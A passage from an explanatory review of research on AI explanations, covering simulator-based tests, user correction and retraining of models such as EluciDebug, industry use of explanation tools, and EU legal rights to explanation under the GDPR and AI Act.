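- Repeat the test often enough for stable estimates, and report the size of each effect as well as its statistical significance.
- Choose new or difficult tasks that a simulator can't solve from what it already knows.

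### Why the positive and sceptical results can both hold

The shortcut that Poché and colleagues describe can't easily account for the gains that Mayne and colleagues measured. A simulator can solve the task itself with or without an explanation, which raises the baseline and leaves less to gain. The gains in the sceptical study were smaller. They were one to three points on a baseline of about 66%, which is a normalized gain of roughly 3% to 9%, compared with 11% to 37% for Mayne and colleagues.

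The tasks explain part of the difference. Any capable language model can classify a film review as positive or negative, but it can't determine in advance whether another model will predict heart disease in a particular 45-year-old, so information about that model's criteria is more useful to it. Poché and colleagues' results fit this account, since explanations helped most when the classes were hard to separate, such as anger and annoyance. Their simulators were also fairly small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and wrote no reasoning before answering. More capable simulators might have made better use of the explanations.

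For explanations, Mayne and colleagues used the models' own accounts of which details mattered, whereas Poché and colleagues mostly used lists of words. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that the kind of explanation makes a difference. The researchers looked for unexpected behaviour in real conversations and edited the prompts to find its causes. For example, Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

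The simulators then had to predict whether such an edit would change the model's behaviour. They could consult three tools that describe a model's internal activity, but none improved their predictions. The result was the same with three capable simulators, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so weak simulators are an unlikely explanation. The tools' descriptions usually included both the edited feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever stated that one caused the other. For one tool, the researchers found an explicit causal statement in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit mattered. Self-explanations usually do include causal claims, which a simulator can use when they are true.

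### What a simulator's gain means for people

A large, well-measured gain for a simulator might not carry over to people. In the one study here that gave simulators and people the same kinds of question, simulators gained 15 to 31 points and people gained 2. The rule about declining to guess inflated the simulators' gains, but it probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

The size of a gain also depends on the reader. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, explanations raised one open simulator's accuracy by 11.9 points but Gemini 3 Flash's by only 4.8. The five simulators largely agreed on which models had the more informative explanations, but this doesn't show that people would agree with them, and nobody knows which simulator, if any, responds to explanations as a human reader such as a loan officer would.

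Some gains from explanations may come from correcting mistakes that people don't make. Without explanations, Mayne and colleagues' simulators predicted too many changes in the model's answers. One predicted a change in 39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and explanations reduced this to 20%. Hong and Roth's participants, by contrast, often assumed that a similar question would get the same answer, so explanations that mainly discourage readers from expecting changes would help them much less.

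Unlike an officer, a simulator can also process a 700-word reasoning text without tiring or skipping the middle, and it doesn't have to remember last week's explanation when today's application arrives. Its score doesn't show whether an officer would be overconfident. Hong and Roth's participants became much more confident but barely more accurate, and a test with only simulators would have missed this.

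Simulators are still useful for testing many explanations cheaply. A bank with 30 possible formats could test them all on simulators, then give officers a few that did well, a few that did badly and a version with no explanation. It should include the formats that did badly because a simulator may fail to use an explanation that would help a person. If the officers' predictions improved most with the formats that did best on simulators, the bank would have some reason to use simulators for its next round of similar explanations.

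## Experiments in which users correct and retrain a model

In a prediction test, the model stays the same whatever people learn about it. Other researchers let people change the model, usually in a loop:

1. The system shows a prediction and an explanation of it.
2. The user finds a fault in the prediction or in the reasons for it.
3. The user enters a correction, such as a new label or a different weight.
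4. The system updates the model.
5. The user checks whether the new predictions are better.

For example, a loan officer sees that the network rejected an applicant for moving house often, tells it to give moves less weight, and checks how it handles the next applications. This process can fail at any step. The officer may misread the explanation, the interface may not let them enter the correction, or the update may make the network get predictions wrong that it previously got right.

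### How EluciDebug sorts messages

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes EluciDebug, an email-like prototype that supports the whole loop of explanation, correction and retraining. In the experiment, it sorted messages from online discussion groups into hockey and baseball folders.

EluciDebug uses a naive Bayes classifier, which works by counting words. It gives each folder a score and picks the folder with the higher one:

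score = share of all sorted messages that are in the folder × probability of each word of the message in that folder

It estimates the probability of a word from the messages already in the folder:

probability of a word = (smoothing term + occurrences of the word) / (sum of all smoothing terms + occurrences of all words)

The smoothing term is normally 1. Without it, a single word that had never appeared in a folder would reduce that folder's score to zero.

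For each message, the screen shows a cloud of the words that affected its classification. The size of a word reflects the ratio between its probabilities in the two folders, and its colour shows which folder it favours. Below the cloud, a bar chart shows how many messages each folder holds, because a folder with more messages gets a higher score. A separate chart lists every word the classifier uses, with one bar per folder. Users can add words, remove them, or drag a bar up or down. After each change, arrows mark the predictions that became more or less confident, and a grey background marks those that switched folders. Users can undo as many changes as they like.

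### A correction in numbers

In an invented example, two folders hold five messages each, and the classifier's ten words occur 40 times in total in each folder. Smoothing adds 1 to each word's count, so the denominator is 50 for both folders. A new message about hockey contains "ice" and "player" once each and none of the other eight words.

| | Hockey | Baseball |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrences of "ice" so far | 1 | 0 |
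| Probability of "ice" | 2/50 = 0.04 | 1/50 = 0.02 |
| Occurrences of "player" so far | 3 | 11 |
| Probability of "player" | 4/50 = 0.08 | 12/50 = 0.24 |
| Score | 0.5 × 0.04 × 0.08 = 0.0016 | 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.24 = 0.0024 |

The classifier picks baseball with 60% confidence (0.0024/0.0040). The user sees that "player" outweighed "ice" and drags the hockey bar for "ice" up, which raises the word's smoothing term from 1 to 6. This has the same effect as five more occurrences of "ice" in hockey messages. The hockey denominator grows to 55, the probability of "ice" rises to 7/55, and that of "player" falls slightly to 4/55. The hockey score becomes 0.5 × 7/55 × 4/55, or about 0.0046, and the classifier picks hockey with 66% confidence.

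The user could instead have labelled the message "hockey". That adds one message and one occurrence of each of its words to the hockey folder, which gives hockey a confidence of 58%. But it also makes "player" a little more typical of hockey, which the user may not have wanted. Both corrections count as retraining here because they change numbers that the classifier learned. EluciDebug also enlarges the user's edit as labelled messages accumulate, so that the edit keeps its effect.

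### What 77 people learned and what they corrected

Kulesza and colleagues recruited 77 people with little or no programming experience. Forty used EluciDebug. The other 37, the control group, used a version that had no explanations and only allowed them to label messages. Everyone started with five messages in each folder and 1,185 unsorted ones, and had 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible.

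The researchers then tested understanding with new topics, swimming and tennis. Participants saw three messages, supposedly the only ones the software had learned from, and said how it would classify twelve other messages and why. Each classification depended on a single factor: an obvious word, a subtle word (one that happened to appear in the three messages but isn't usually linked to the topic), or the number of messages per topic. A researcher who didn't know which version each participant had used graded only the reasons, giving 2 points for a correct reason and 1 for a partly correct one.

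| Reason tested | Maximum | Control group | EluciDebug group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious words | 8 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| Subtle words | 8 | 2.8 | 6.8 |
| Number of messages per topic | 8 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Total | 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |

The EluciDebug group's total was 52% higher. However, its members had a chart of the classifier's words during this test, like the one on their screens, and the control group did not. Most of the difference came from the subtle words, which people could find on such a chart. The result shows that people can use the chart to explain predictions, but not how much they would have known without it. Most people in both groups got none of the questions about folder size right, although the EluciDebug group had seen a bar chart of folder sizes for half an hour.

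The researchers measured the classifiers with the F1 score, which combines the share of messages in a folder that belong there with the share of messages belonging there that the classifier found. A perfect classifier scores 1. Each action by the EluciDebug group raised F1 by 0.34% on average, compared with 0.16% for the control group. The claim that corrections were up to twice as efficient is based on this difference. The final scores were 0.85 for the EluciDebug group and 0.77 for the control group.

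That comparison limited the control group's classifier to the ten words that best separated the folders, while EluciDebug users added 34.5 words on average and removed 8.2. When the researchers rebuilt the classifiers with every word in the messages each person had labelled, the control group's were better, at 0.94 to 0.87, even though that group had scored lower on understanding. Its members had labelled 182 messages each, and the EluciDebug users 47. The control group was never ahead after equal numbers of actions, but labelling is quick, and both groups had the same half hour.

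Across all participants, understanding and F1 were weakly correlated (0.28). The correlation may not mean that understanding helped people correct the classifier, because EluciDebug raised both scores and could have produced it by itself.

### Corrections that made the model worse

An earlier prototype was much less successful. In *Explanatory Debugging* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2010), 74 people taught a program to label segments of transcripts, for example as "Seeking Information". Participants could correct a label and highlight the words that justified the correction. The researchers compared a program that learned from the labels and the highlighted words with one that learned from the labels alone.

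Participants used two of four versions of the screen. The reasons improved the program significantly in only one version, which added displays of the program's confidence and of how often it used each label. The average improvement in that version was 18%, with individual results from −33% to +204%. Another version instead gave more detail about the program's logic, a third included everything, and a fourth had only the basics. None of these three brought a significant improvement, and in all of them many of the changes did more harm than good.

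More detail about a program's reasons therefore doesn't guarantee better corrections. Some displays also influenced people in ways the designers hadn't intended. One participant who saw the chart of label frequencies felt driven to make the labels equally common, and so probably favoured some labels over others. A loan officer who saw that the network refused 70% of applicants might similarly start correcting refusals just to even out the numbers.

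### Five days with a music recommender

Only the listener can judge whether a correction to a music recommender worked. In *Tell Me More?* (2012), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues had 62 people use a personalised internet radio service for five days. Participants could rate songs, say that a song was too mellow, or ask for more garage rock. All of them had a 15-minute lesson on the controls, and 30 had another 15 minutes on how the service worked, including how it judged whether two artists were similar by comparing the words people use to describe them.

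Participants answered six multiple-choice questions about how to get the service to do something. The researchers added points for right answers and subtracted them for wrong ones, and both amounts grew with the number of options a participant had ruled out. The group with the extra lesson scored higher on both the first and the last day. Neither group's average changed significantly between those days, so use alone taught people little about how the service worked. Yet the average confidence rating in the group without the lesson rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7.

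According to the paper's abstract, people whose mental models improved most were significantly more likely to get the service to work to their satisfaction. The evidence for this is thin, because improvement explained only about 6% of the differences in satisfaction and the result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). Neither the final score nor the extra lesson predicted satisfaction. People who improved more were also more likely to say that adjusting the service had been worth the effort, but improvement explained only 7% of the differences in those answers. Satisfaction also depended on other things, such as the music library, which had songs by only about 5,300 artists and lacked some people's favourites.

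In a 2013 experiment by Kulesza and colleagues, 17 people read paper explanations of song recommendations but did not correct the recommender. The findings concern whether people will read an explanation closely enough to find a fault. The two groups with the most complete explanations saw the most benefit in reading them relative to the effort. The group whose explanations were complete but oversimplified trusted them least. At some point every participant assumed that the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice. Someone who believes this will waste time looking for a way to correct something the recommender doesn't use. EluciDebug's designers drew on these results when they chose to describe the classifier fully but start it with only ten words.

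### Telling a model what to ignore

EluciDebug users can edit a word's weight because the classifier has a readable number for each word and folder. A neural network has no such numbers, so researchers have people correct its explanations instead. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that mistakes a husky for a wolf because of the snow behind it. The explanation highlights the snow, and the user marks it as irrelevant.

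To make the network obey, developers can change its loss, the quantity that training minimises. In 2017 Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed a loss known as "right for the right reasons". In simplified form:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × sum of (m × r)²

The sum runs over all inputs of the training examples. For each input, m is 1 if the user marked it as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The input's relevance, r, is measured by how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. λ is the weight of the penalty.

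Suppose a loan officer marks the years at an address as irrelevant. In a model that only adds up weighted inputs, an input's relevance is its weight. Model A gives this input a weight of 1 and has a prediction loss of 0.30. Model B gives it a weight of 0.1 and predicts slightly worse, with a loss of 0.34. If λ is 0.1, the totals are 0.30 + 0.1 × 1² = 0.40 for A and 0.34 + 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.341 for B, so training selects B. If λ is 0.01, the totals are 0.31 and 0.3401, so training selects A despite the officer's correction.

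The penalty also has limits that no choice of λ can remove. It acts only on the inputs the user marked, so a network penalised for using the address can shift to something correlated with it, such as the applicant's age. If the measure of relevance it relies on is unfaithful, training may improve the explanation without changing the network's behaviour. A highlight also shows which area matters but not which feature of that area, as with the foxes that Colin and colleagues used, so a user who marks a whole area as irrelevant may remove something the network needs.

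Another method, CAIPI, changes the data instead of the loss. It makes copies of the husky picture, replaces the snow with random values, keeps the correct label and retrains the model on the enlarged set. This works for models for which relevance can't be computed from small changes, but the extra examples take up storage. Teso and colleagues cite a comparison of several such methods in which none was best on every measure.

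None of these methods requires much understanding of the network. The user has to recognise the snow in the highlighted area and know that snow is irrelevant to whether an animal is a dog or a wolf, which is knowledge about animals. Someone could do this many times and still be unable to predict how the network will classify a wolf on grass.

### Scoring explanations by the faults people fix

If explanations help people correct models, the improvement could serve as a score for the explanations. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (Idahl, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) proposes a benchmark for developers of text classifiers. In one proposed set-up, people see a faulty model's predictions and explanations and suggest changes, and the researchers then retrain the model. The score is the change in the model's performance on test data.

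The score needs a baseline, just as a simulatability gain does. Suppose the model's accuracy rises from 70% to 82% when the people correcting it see explanations, and from 70% to 78% when they see only predictions. The explanations then account for 4 of the 12 points.

Researchers also need to know what the fault is, so they plant one, called a decoy. Idahl and colleagues removed every negative review containing the word "movie" from a set of film reviews. A model trained on the rest learned to treat "movie" as a sign of praise. On test reviews that contained the word, its accuracy fell to 47.5%, no better than guessing. The remaining reviews still read naturally, whereas an earlier decoy consisted of the words "text" and "video" inserted at random places, which readers might notice without any explanation. The test data must not contain the decoy, or a model that relied on it would score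 better than one that users had repaired.

Finding the fault is often harder than fixing it. Fewer than 3.3% of the reviews revealed the problem with "movie", so a person who read 20 random reviews with explanations would have at most an even chance of seeing one that did. Many experiments avoid this difficulty by showing people only faulty cases, which makes explanations look more useful than they would be in practice. Idahl and colleagues describe the benchmark's design but didn't run it, so their paper doesn't establish which explanations would do well on it.

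### Healthcare workers edit the training data

Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025), in *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, had people correct a model by changing its training data. The 74 participants were doctors, nurses, paramedics and trainees who had cared for people with diabetes. They worked with a model that predicts type 2 diabetes from female patients' records, which include blood glucose, body mass index and age. The records had obvious faults, such as many zeros in place of measurements.

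Half the participants could leave out variables and set upper and lower limits for the rest. The other half could only review corrections proposed by an algorithm and choose which to apply. Everyone saw a dashboard with explanations of the model and the data, and had ten minutes to retrain the model as often as they liked.

Of the participants with direct control, 84% ended with a more accurate model than the original, compared with 67% of those who chose among automatic corrections. Accuracy improved in 71% of attempts made with direct control and 51% of those made with automatic corrections, so even the more successful group often made changes that didn't help. Some participants grew sceptical when their changes made the model worse, and one thought it too risky to alter medical data directly.

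The better models didn't come with clearly better understanding. Participants answered questions about what drove the model's predictions before and after the task. Scores rose significantly in the group with direct control (p = 0.019) but not in the other (p = 0.093). However, the two groups' gains didn't differ significantly (p = 0.68), so the results don't show that direct control taught people more. Changes in trust and perceived understanding didn't differ significantly between the groups either.

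An increase in accuracy can also be misleading when users choose the data. A nurse who excludes patients over 70 might get a model that does well on everyone else and badly on them. Bhattacharya and colleagues warn that direct control by users can introduce bias or fit a model too closely to its data. They recommend that AI specialists check the changes and that users be able to undo them.

### Soccer players correct a program

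Users can also correct a program that a language model wrote for them. In *Interactive Program Generation for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations*, Kim, He and colleagues (2025) asked 20 experienced soccer players to teach a tactic, such as luring a defender away from a teammate. Each player wore a headset, acted out the tactic among virtual players and talked through it. A model that processes both images and text turned the recording into a program.

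The players saw a diagram of the program's decisions, but not its code, and watched an avatar run the program while a voice gave the reasons for each move. They corrected the program by speaking and pointing, and the model rewrote it. Most players gave feedback only once because time was short.

The researchers compared each diagram with the player's own sketch of the tactic. Before feedback, the diagrams contained an average of 77% of the steps and connections in the sketches. Feedback raised this by 17 percentage points in the 12 cases they analysed (p = 0.03). The players also scored the avatar's performance against a list of requirements. This score rose by 7 points from an average of 70%, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

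Seven of the 20 players saw no improvement on either measure, yet 18 had said that correcting the system was easy. Kim and colleagues traced the failures to three causes, which overlapped in at least one case:

- **Stuck programs:** in four cases the program waited for a condition that never occurred, and the system didn't show which one.
- **Missing functions:** two players wanted the avatar to run in a curve, but the system could produce only direct paths.
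- **Lost context:** in two cases the model repaired the program without the original recording and deleted parts the player wanted to keep. One player had ended the feedback by saying that they could stop there, and the model cut the program short.

The players who wanted a curved run knew exactly what was wrong and how to fix it. They failed because of a limit in the system, so their failure is not evidence about their understanding.

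### Can users tell whether a correction worked?

At the last step of the loop, users judge the updated model. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) tested how giving feedback affects that judgement, using systems that never changed. In the first experiment, 107 people reviewed three rounds of photographs in which a supposed AI had drawn boxes around faces. Some said only whether each result was right, and others also corrected the boxes. The researchers told about half of each group that the system would learn from their feedback, but its accuracy stayed at 80% throughout.

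On average, people thought the system was less accurate in the third round than in the first. Those who corrected boxes were more inclined to think it had gotten worse. According to the abstract, giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy. In this experiment, however, trust didn't differ significantly, and the difference in perceived accuracy was borderline (p = 0.050) and reported as not significant in the results section.

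In two further experiments, with 144 and 94 people, a program sorted passages from history and computer science textbooks and listed the five words that most influenced it. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the label, and some also changed the list of words. This time people in all groups came to think the program was getting more accurate, although its accuracy was again 80% in every round. The kind of feedback made no significant difference.

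Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that fixing a box feels like cleaning up an obvious error, whereas choosing the most relevant words feels like shaping the program to one's own way of thinking. That is plausible, but the tasks also differed in other ways, such as using text instead of pictures. Participants saw changes that hadn't happened, so a loan officer's feeling that the network has improved since her corrections is poor evidence that it has. She needs a count of the network's right and wrong decisions on applications she didn't use for the corrections.

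### Which corrections retrain a language model?

A bank that uses a language model for loan advice might want it to stop penalising people who move often. The table shows several ways to do this.

| Correction | What changes | Retraining? |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction in the conversation | The text the model receives | No |
| A saved preference | Text that the software adds to later conversations | No |
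| A rule applied after the model runs | The final output | No |
| Fine-tuning on corrected answers | The model's weights | Yes |

An officer can check which kind of correction she has made by trying to undo it. If she deletes an instruction or a saved preference, the next conversation starts from the same model as before. After fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, there is no such text to delete, and the bank would have to restore the old weights. A company that collects users' instructions and later trains on them is also retraining the model, but a user has little chance of finding out what her own contribution changed.

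In Kim and colleagues' study, players corrected a program by giving instructions. The program's rules changed, so the system arguably relearned the tactic, but the weights of the model that wrote the program stayed the same. The two cases of lost context show that the model can use an earlier explanation only if the software includes it in the input again, which is a weakness of this method.

The third method places rules on top of a model. Teso and colleagues describe a system in which experts edit rules that approximate the model's behaviour, for instance by raising an age limit, and the software uses these edits to adjust the model's predictions. They compare it to a sticking plaster, because results deteriorate when the desired behaviour differs too much from the model's own. Another system, which retrains the model on artificial examples that follow the experts' rules, handles large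 changes better.

The choice matters to anyone who counts the power to retrain as part of transparency, because an officer may be able to use instructions to correct every answer she sees without being able to change the weights.

### What a successful correction shows

When a model improves after a user corrects it, the user has supplied useful information, but not necessarily about the model. EluciDebug's control group knew the difference between hockey and baseball, and their labels were enough to produce very accurate classifiers. The healthcare workers who chose among automatic corrections often improved the diabetes model, but an algorithm had found the faults for them.

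Users can also understand a model and make it worse. Suppose an officer knows every point value on the loan card but believes that people who stay at one address are much more reliable than they really are. She raises the reward from 1 point a year to 3 and correctly works out who will now be approved, but the bank loses money on them because she was wrong about borrowers. We can't distinguish her from someone who dragged bars at random by looking only at the model's accuracy. The 2010 study, in which many corrections did harm, didn't separate these explanations either.

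A correction is better evidence of understanding if the user predicts its effects before seeing them. Suppose the bank lets an officer cut the penalty for a missed payment from 3 points to 2, then asks her to predict which of three refused applicants will now reach the 8 points they need.

| Applicant | Old score | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 50,000, two missed payments, two years at the address | 10 − 6 + 2 = 6 | 10 − 4 + 2 = 8 | Approve |
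| Income 40,000, two missed payments, one year at the address | 8 − 6 + 1 = 3 | 8 − 4 + 1 = 5 | Refuse |
| Income 60,000, three missed payments, three years at the address | 12 − 9 + 3 = 6 | 12 − 6 + 3 = 9 | Approve |

An officer who knows how the card works will be right about all three applicants, while one who thinks the change means only that two missed payments are now acceptable and three are not will be right about only the first. Whether the new penalty is good for the bank is a separate question that depends on how many of the newly approved applicants repay their loans.

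## What people are told about systems in use

In an experiment, researchers decide who sees an explanation, but at a bank that depends on the bank's choices and on the law. Interviews with staff give some idea of who receives explanations in practice, and court rulings establish who is entitled to one.

### Who received explanations in 2019

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists whose teams didn't yet use explanation tools, and they described what they wanted from them. The other 30 or so came from about 20 companies, non-profits and universities. In interviews lasting from half an hour to two hours, they said whether their organisations used explanations and, if so, what kind and for whom.

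Explanations went mostly to developers, who used them to find faults in a model before release, and next most often to domain experts such as loan officers and content moderators. Of the eight example deployments that Bhatt and colleagues list, five gave explanations to developers and one each to loan officers, insurance analysts and content moderators. None gave them to affected persons. All eight explained single outputs, and no interviewee reported giving anyone a global explanation. A loan officer at one of these organisations might therefore learn why the model gave one applicant a low score, but would not see anything like the loan card.

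The organisations compared explanations by mathematical criteria. For the loan officers' explanations, the criterion was completeness, which roughly means that the inputs' contributions add up to the output. (Kulesza and colleagues use the same word for how much of a system an explanation covers.) The refused applicant's contributions of +10, −6 and +2 meet this criterion because they add up to the output of 6, and they would meet it even if no officer understood them.

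Interviewees had several reasons for keeping explanations in-house. Explanations often clashed with what experts believed, partly because models pick up correlations that aren't causal. Some kinds took too long to compute while a customer waited, and some could expose private information from the training data. It was also hard to generate counterfactuals describing changes a real person could make.

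Most organisations in the second group belonged to the Partnership on AI, a body that promotes good practice, so they had probably given explanations more thought than the average firm. The interviews also rely on what staff said about their own organisations, so they can show that applicants rarely received explanations, but not how loan officers interpreted the ones they got.

### How data scientists read the charts

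In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied whether data scientists could understand the interpretability tools made mainly for them. They interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, such as missing values filled in badly. They then planted these problems in US census data, trained models to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and watched 11 data scientists from a large technology company explore the results.

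Six of the 11 participants used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input, and a person can look at each curve directly. The other five used SHAP charts of a more complex model. Everyone had a printed tutorial. On average, participants noticed between two and three of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

For one of the problems they planted, the researchers replaced the real age of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average, so the model learned that people aged 38 earn unusually well. Only 4 of the 11 participants showed any suspicion. Another participant saw the spike and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", adding that it made sense. Some participants trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available.

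In a follow-up survey of 197 people with machine learning experience, about half saw charts with rearranged input names, which made the least important inputs appear to be the most important. They were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, but no less confident that the explanations were, and they rated the model just as ready for use. Across all conditions, about two thirds rated the model's readiness above neutral. Few could correctly describe what the charts displayed.

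Participants read the additive model's charts more accurately than the SHAP charts, but the two tools explained different models, so the charts may not account for the whole difference. People in the survey also couldn't explore the data, as they would at work. But they had training in the field and a tutorial to hand, and a loan officer who received the same charts would usually have neither.

### What has changed since

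Organisations now use explanation tools more. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on how companies work, cites studies since 2023 that describe practitioners using these tools in daily operations and to audit products. Some now adapt the output of SHAP or LIME to highlight what matters to a particular audience. This is a shift from the practice Bhatt and colleagues described, but it doesn't show how many applicants or patients receive any explanation.

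*Position* (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method. They could name several goals. Twenty wanted to increase trust, 20 to understand patterns in data and 18 to debug a model, but only three mentioned compliance with regulations. The sample was small and included only people who already use these methods, so the results are weak evidence about industry as a whole, but they don't suggest that the law had become the main reason to explain a model.

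Practitioners interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) also said that one of their main challenges was telling whether their explanations were any good. Company policy doesn't necessarily help. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026) describes 22 interviews at the BBC, in which the researcher Cools found that the broadcaster's AI principles included transparency but its teams interpreted those principles differently.

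Nahar, Omar and Tjaden (2025), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, tested the effect of policies in two experiments. They asked 194 developers to design explanations for the users of a program that screens for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. Developers in both experiments repeatedly wrote explanations that were technically flawed or hard to interpret. Some relied on medical jargon or ignored how a clinic works. The most common fault was writing for other developers. Nahar and colleagues conclude that policies, even when enforced, are not enough without training and better tools. The participants were typical developers, and many companies would give them this job, though a product team with more time and real users to consult might have done better.

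### Explanations in hospitals

Clinicians are among the users researchers have interviewed most. For *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, researchers showed several kinds of explanation to professionals who treat heart disease. SHAP charts received strong support, although one clinician admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was. Most called the charts intuitive after a brief explanation, and many said the charts matched their experience. For example, one clinician would have expected a certain blood marker to matter most, and in the chart it did.

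This kind of approval is hard to interpret, because a doctor can easily accept a chart that confirms what she already believes, whether or not it's faithful to the model. She may have learned nothing from it about cases where the model and her training disagree. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025), which drew on workshops and a pilot study, likewise found that explanations of single cases increased clinicians' trust particularly when they fitted clinical knowledge. Clinicians in the workshops warned that the charts could be confusing and slow to read on a busy ward, especially when several features together led to a diagnosis.

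Regulators in the same project showed little interest in how a model reached a particular decision. They mainly wanted to be sure that clinicians could use the explanations safely. They were therefore asking for demonstrated understanding, or at least something close to it, since nobody can establish safe use just by reading the explanation.

Some hospital staff are interested in a model's output but not in the model itself, according to two studies cited in the review *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*. Staff in other studies worried that inexperienced colleagues would follow whatever appeared on the screen. Both attitudes are compatible with the argument of Lim and colleagues, who ask only that doctors can learn the elements of a decision that matter to their goals. But interviews can't establish whether a doctor who feels no need to understand the model would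 notice when it was wrong.

Much less evidence comes from affected persons. The closest study is *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (2025), which compares what major online services sent people who asked for their data in 2018 and in 2023. Nearly all the services handled requests satisfactorily, but some replies were much easier to understand than others, and vague wording made it impossible to match the replies with the services' privacy policies. These requests concerned personal data in general, whereas an explanation of an automated refusal would have to convey more and is covered by a separate legal rule.

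### A phone contract for €10 a month

That rule is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. Under Article 15, people can ask an organisation what data it holds about them. If it makes solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, they can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide what that phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

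A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency objected that this would reveal a trade secret, and in October 2019 a federal court ruled against it.

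The agency had told CK little that was useful. It had sent her a score and said that it weighted certain social and demographic data equally. But that score indicated very good credit, whereas the assessment the operator used had led it to refuse her the contract. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the federal court's decision, then decided that the agency had done enough, although the agency had given her no further information. CK sued again.

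An expert appointed by the Vienna court listed the minimum the agency should disclose: the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given CK on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that CK could check this information, the expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after CK's score. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR requires.

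### What the explanation must convey

The court held that CK has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. It called this a "genuine right", although Wachter and colleagues had denied in the title of their paper that the GDPR contains a right to explanation. The right's main purpose is to let people use their other GDPR rights to have a human intervene in an automated decision, to express their point of view and to contest the result, which they can't do effectively without knowing the reasons for the decision.

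The explanation must therefore be faithful, describing what was "actually applied". If the agency's account of equal weighting didn't match the assessment that led to the refusal, the agency has to explain the difference. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, and CK must be able to tell from it which of her data the agency used. The agency can't withhold an explanation because the system is complex.

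The court ruled that neither "a complex mathematical formula" nor a detailed description of every step meets this second requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible. A full record of how the system ran can leave the person without the reasons for its decision. A bank might satisfy the court by printing the loan card, which is short and requires only addition, but not by printing the weights of a neural network.

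The court suggested that, for profiling like CK's, it could be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. On the loan card, the bank could truthfully write to the refused applicant that it would have approved her with an income of 60,000, with one missed payment instead of two, or with four years at her address, and she could easily follow each statement.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that such counterfactuals, LIME, and rules like Anchor's are all of limited value to someone who wants to contest a decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* points out that other information can help, such as how uncertain the model was about the applicant. CK could at least use the explanation alongside her separate right to see the data and check it for errors.

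Guidance can also encourage statements that explain nothing. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts think the GDPR requires, quotes an example from the Article 29 Working Party, the former group of European data protection authorities. In it, a lender tells a refused applicant that credit scoring helps it make fair and responsible decisions, and that it regularly tests its methods. The authorities also expect the lender to explain the score and the rationale. But an applicant who remembered only the reassuring parts would have something close to the placebic explanations that Shymanski and colleagues tested, which were no better than giving no explanation.

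### Trade secrets

Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The court held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a rule, because a member state can't decide the outcome of every conflict between access and secrecy in advance. A company that believes the information contains a trade secret, or personal data about third parties, must give it to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see.

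This arrangement partly solves a problem that Jacovi and Goldberg raised, that people can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it. A judge who has both the agency's letter and its formula can appoint an expert to compare them, which CK can't do. But this protection depends on somebody bringing a case. More than five years passed between the federal court's decision and this ruling, and the dispute over a €10 contract then went back to Vienna. The ruling binds companies across the EU, but it doesn't show how many of their letters comply.

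### Who is owed what under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk systems, which include most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness. The Act distinguishes the deployer, here the bank, from the provider, who develops a system or has it developed. The provider could be a software company that sold the bank the card.

| Rule | Who must explain | To whom | What | Applies from |
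|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation responsible for the automated decision | The person it concerns, on request | Meaningful information about the logic, and about the significance and expected consequences | May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The provider | The deployer | A system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it properly, with clear instructions | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
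| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer | The affected person, on request | A clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements | 2 August 2026, with the limits described below |

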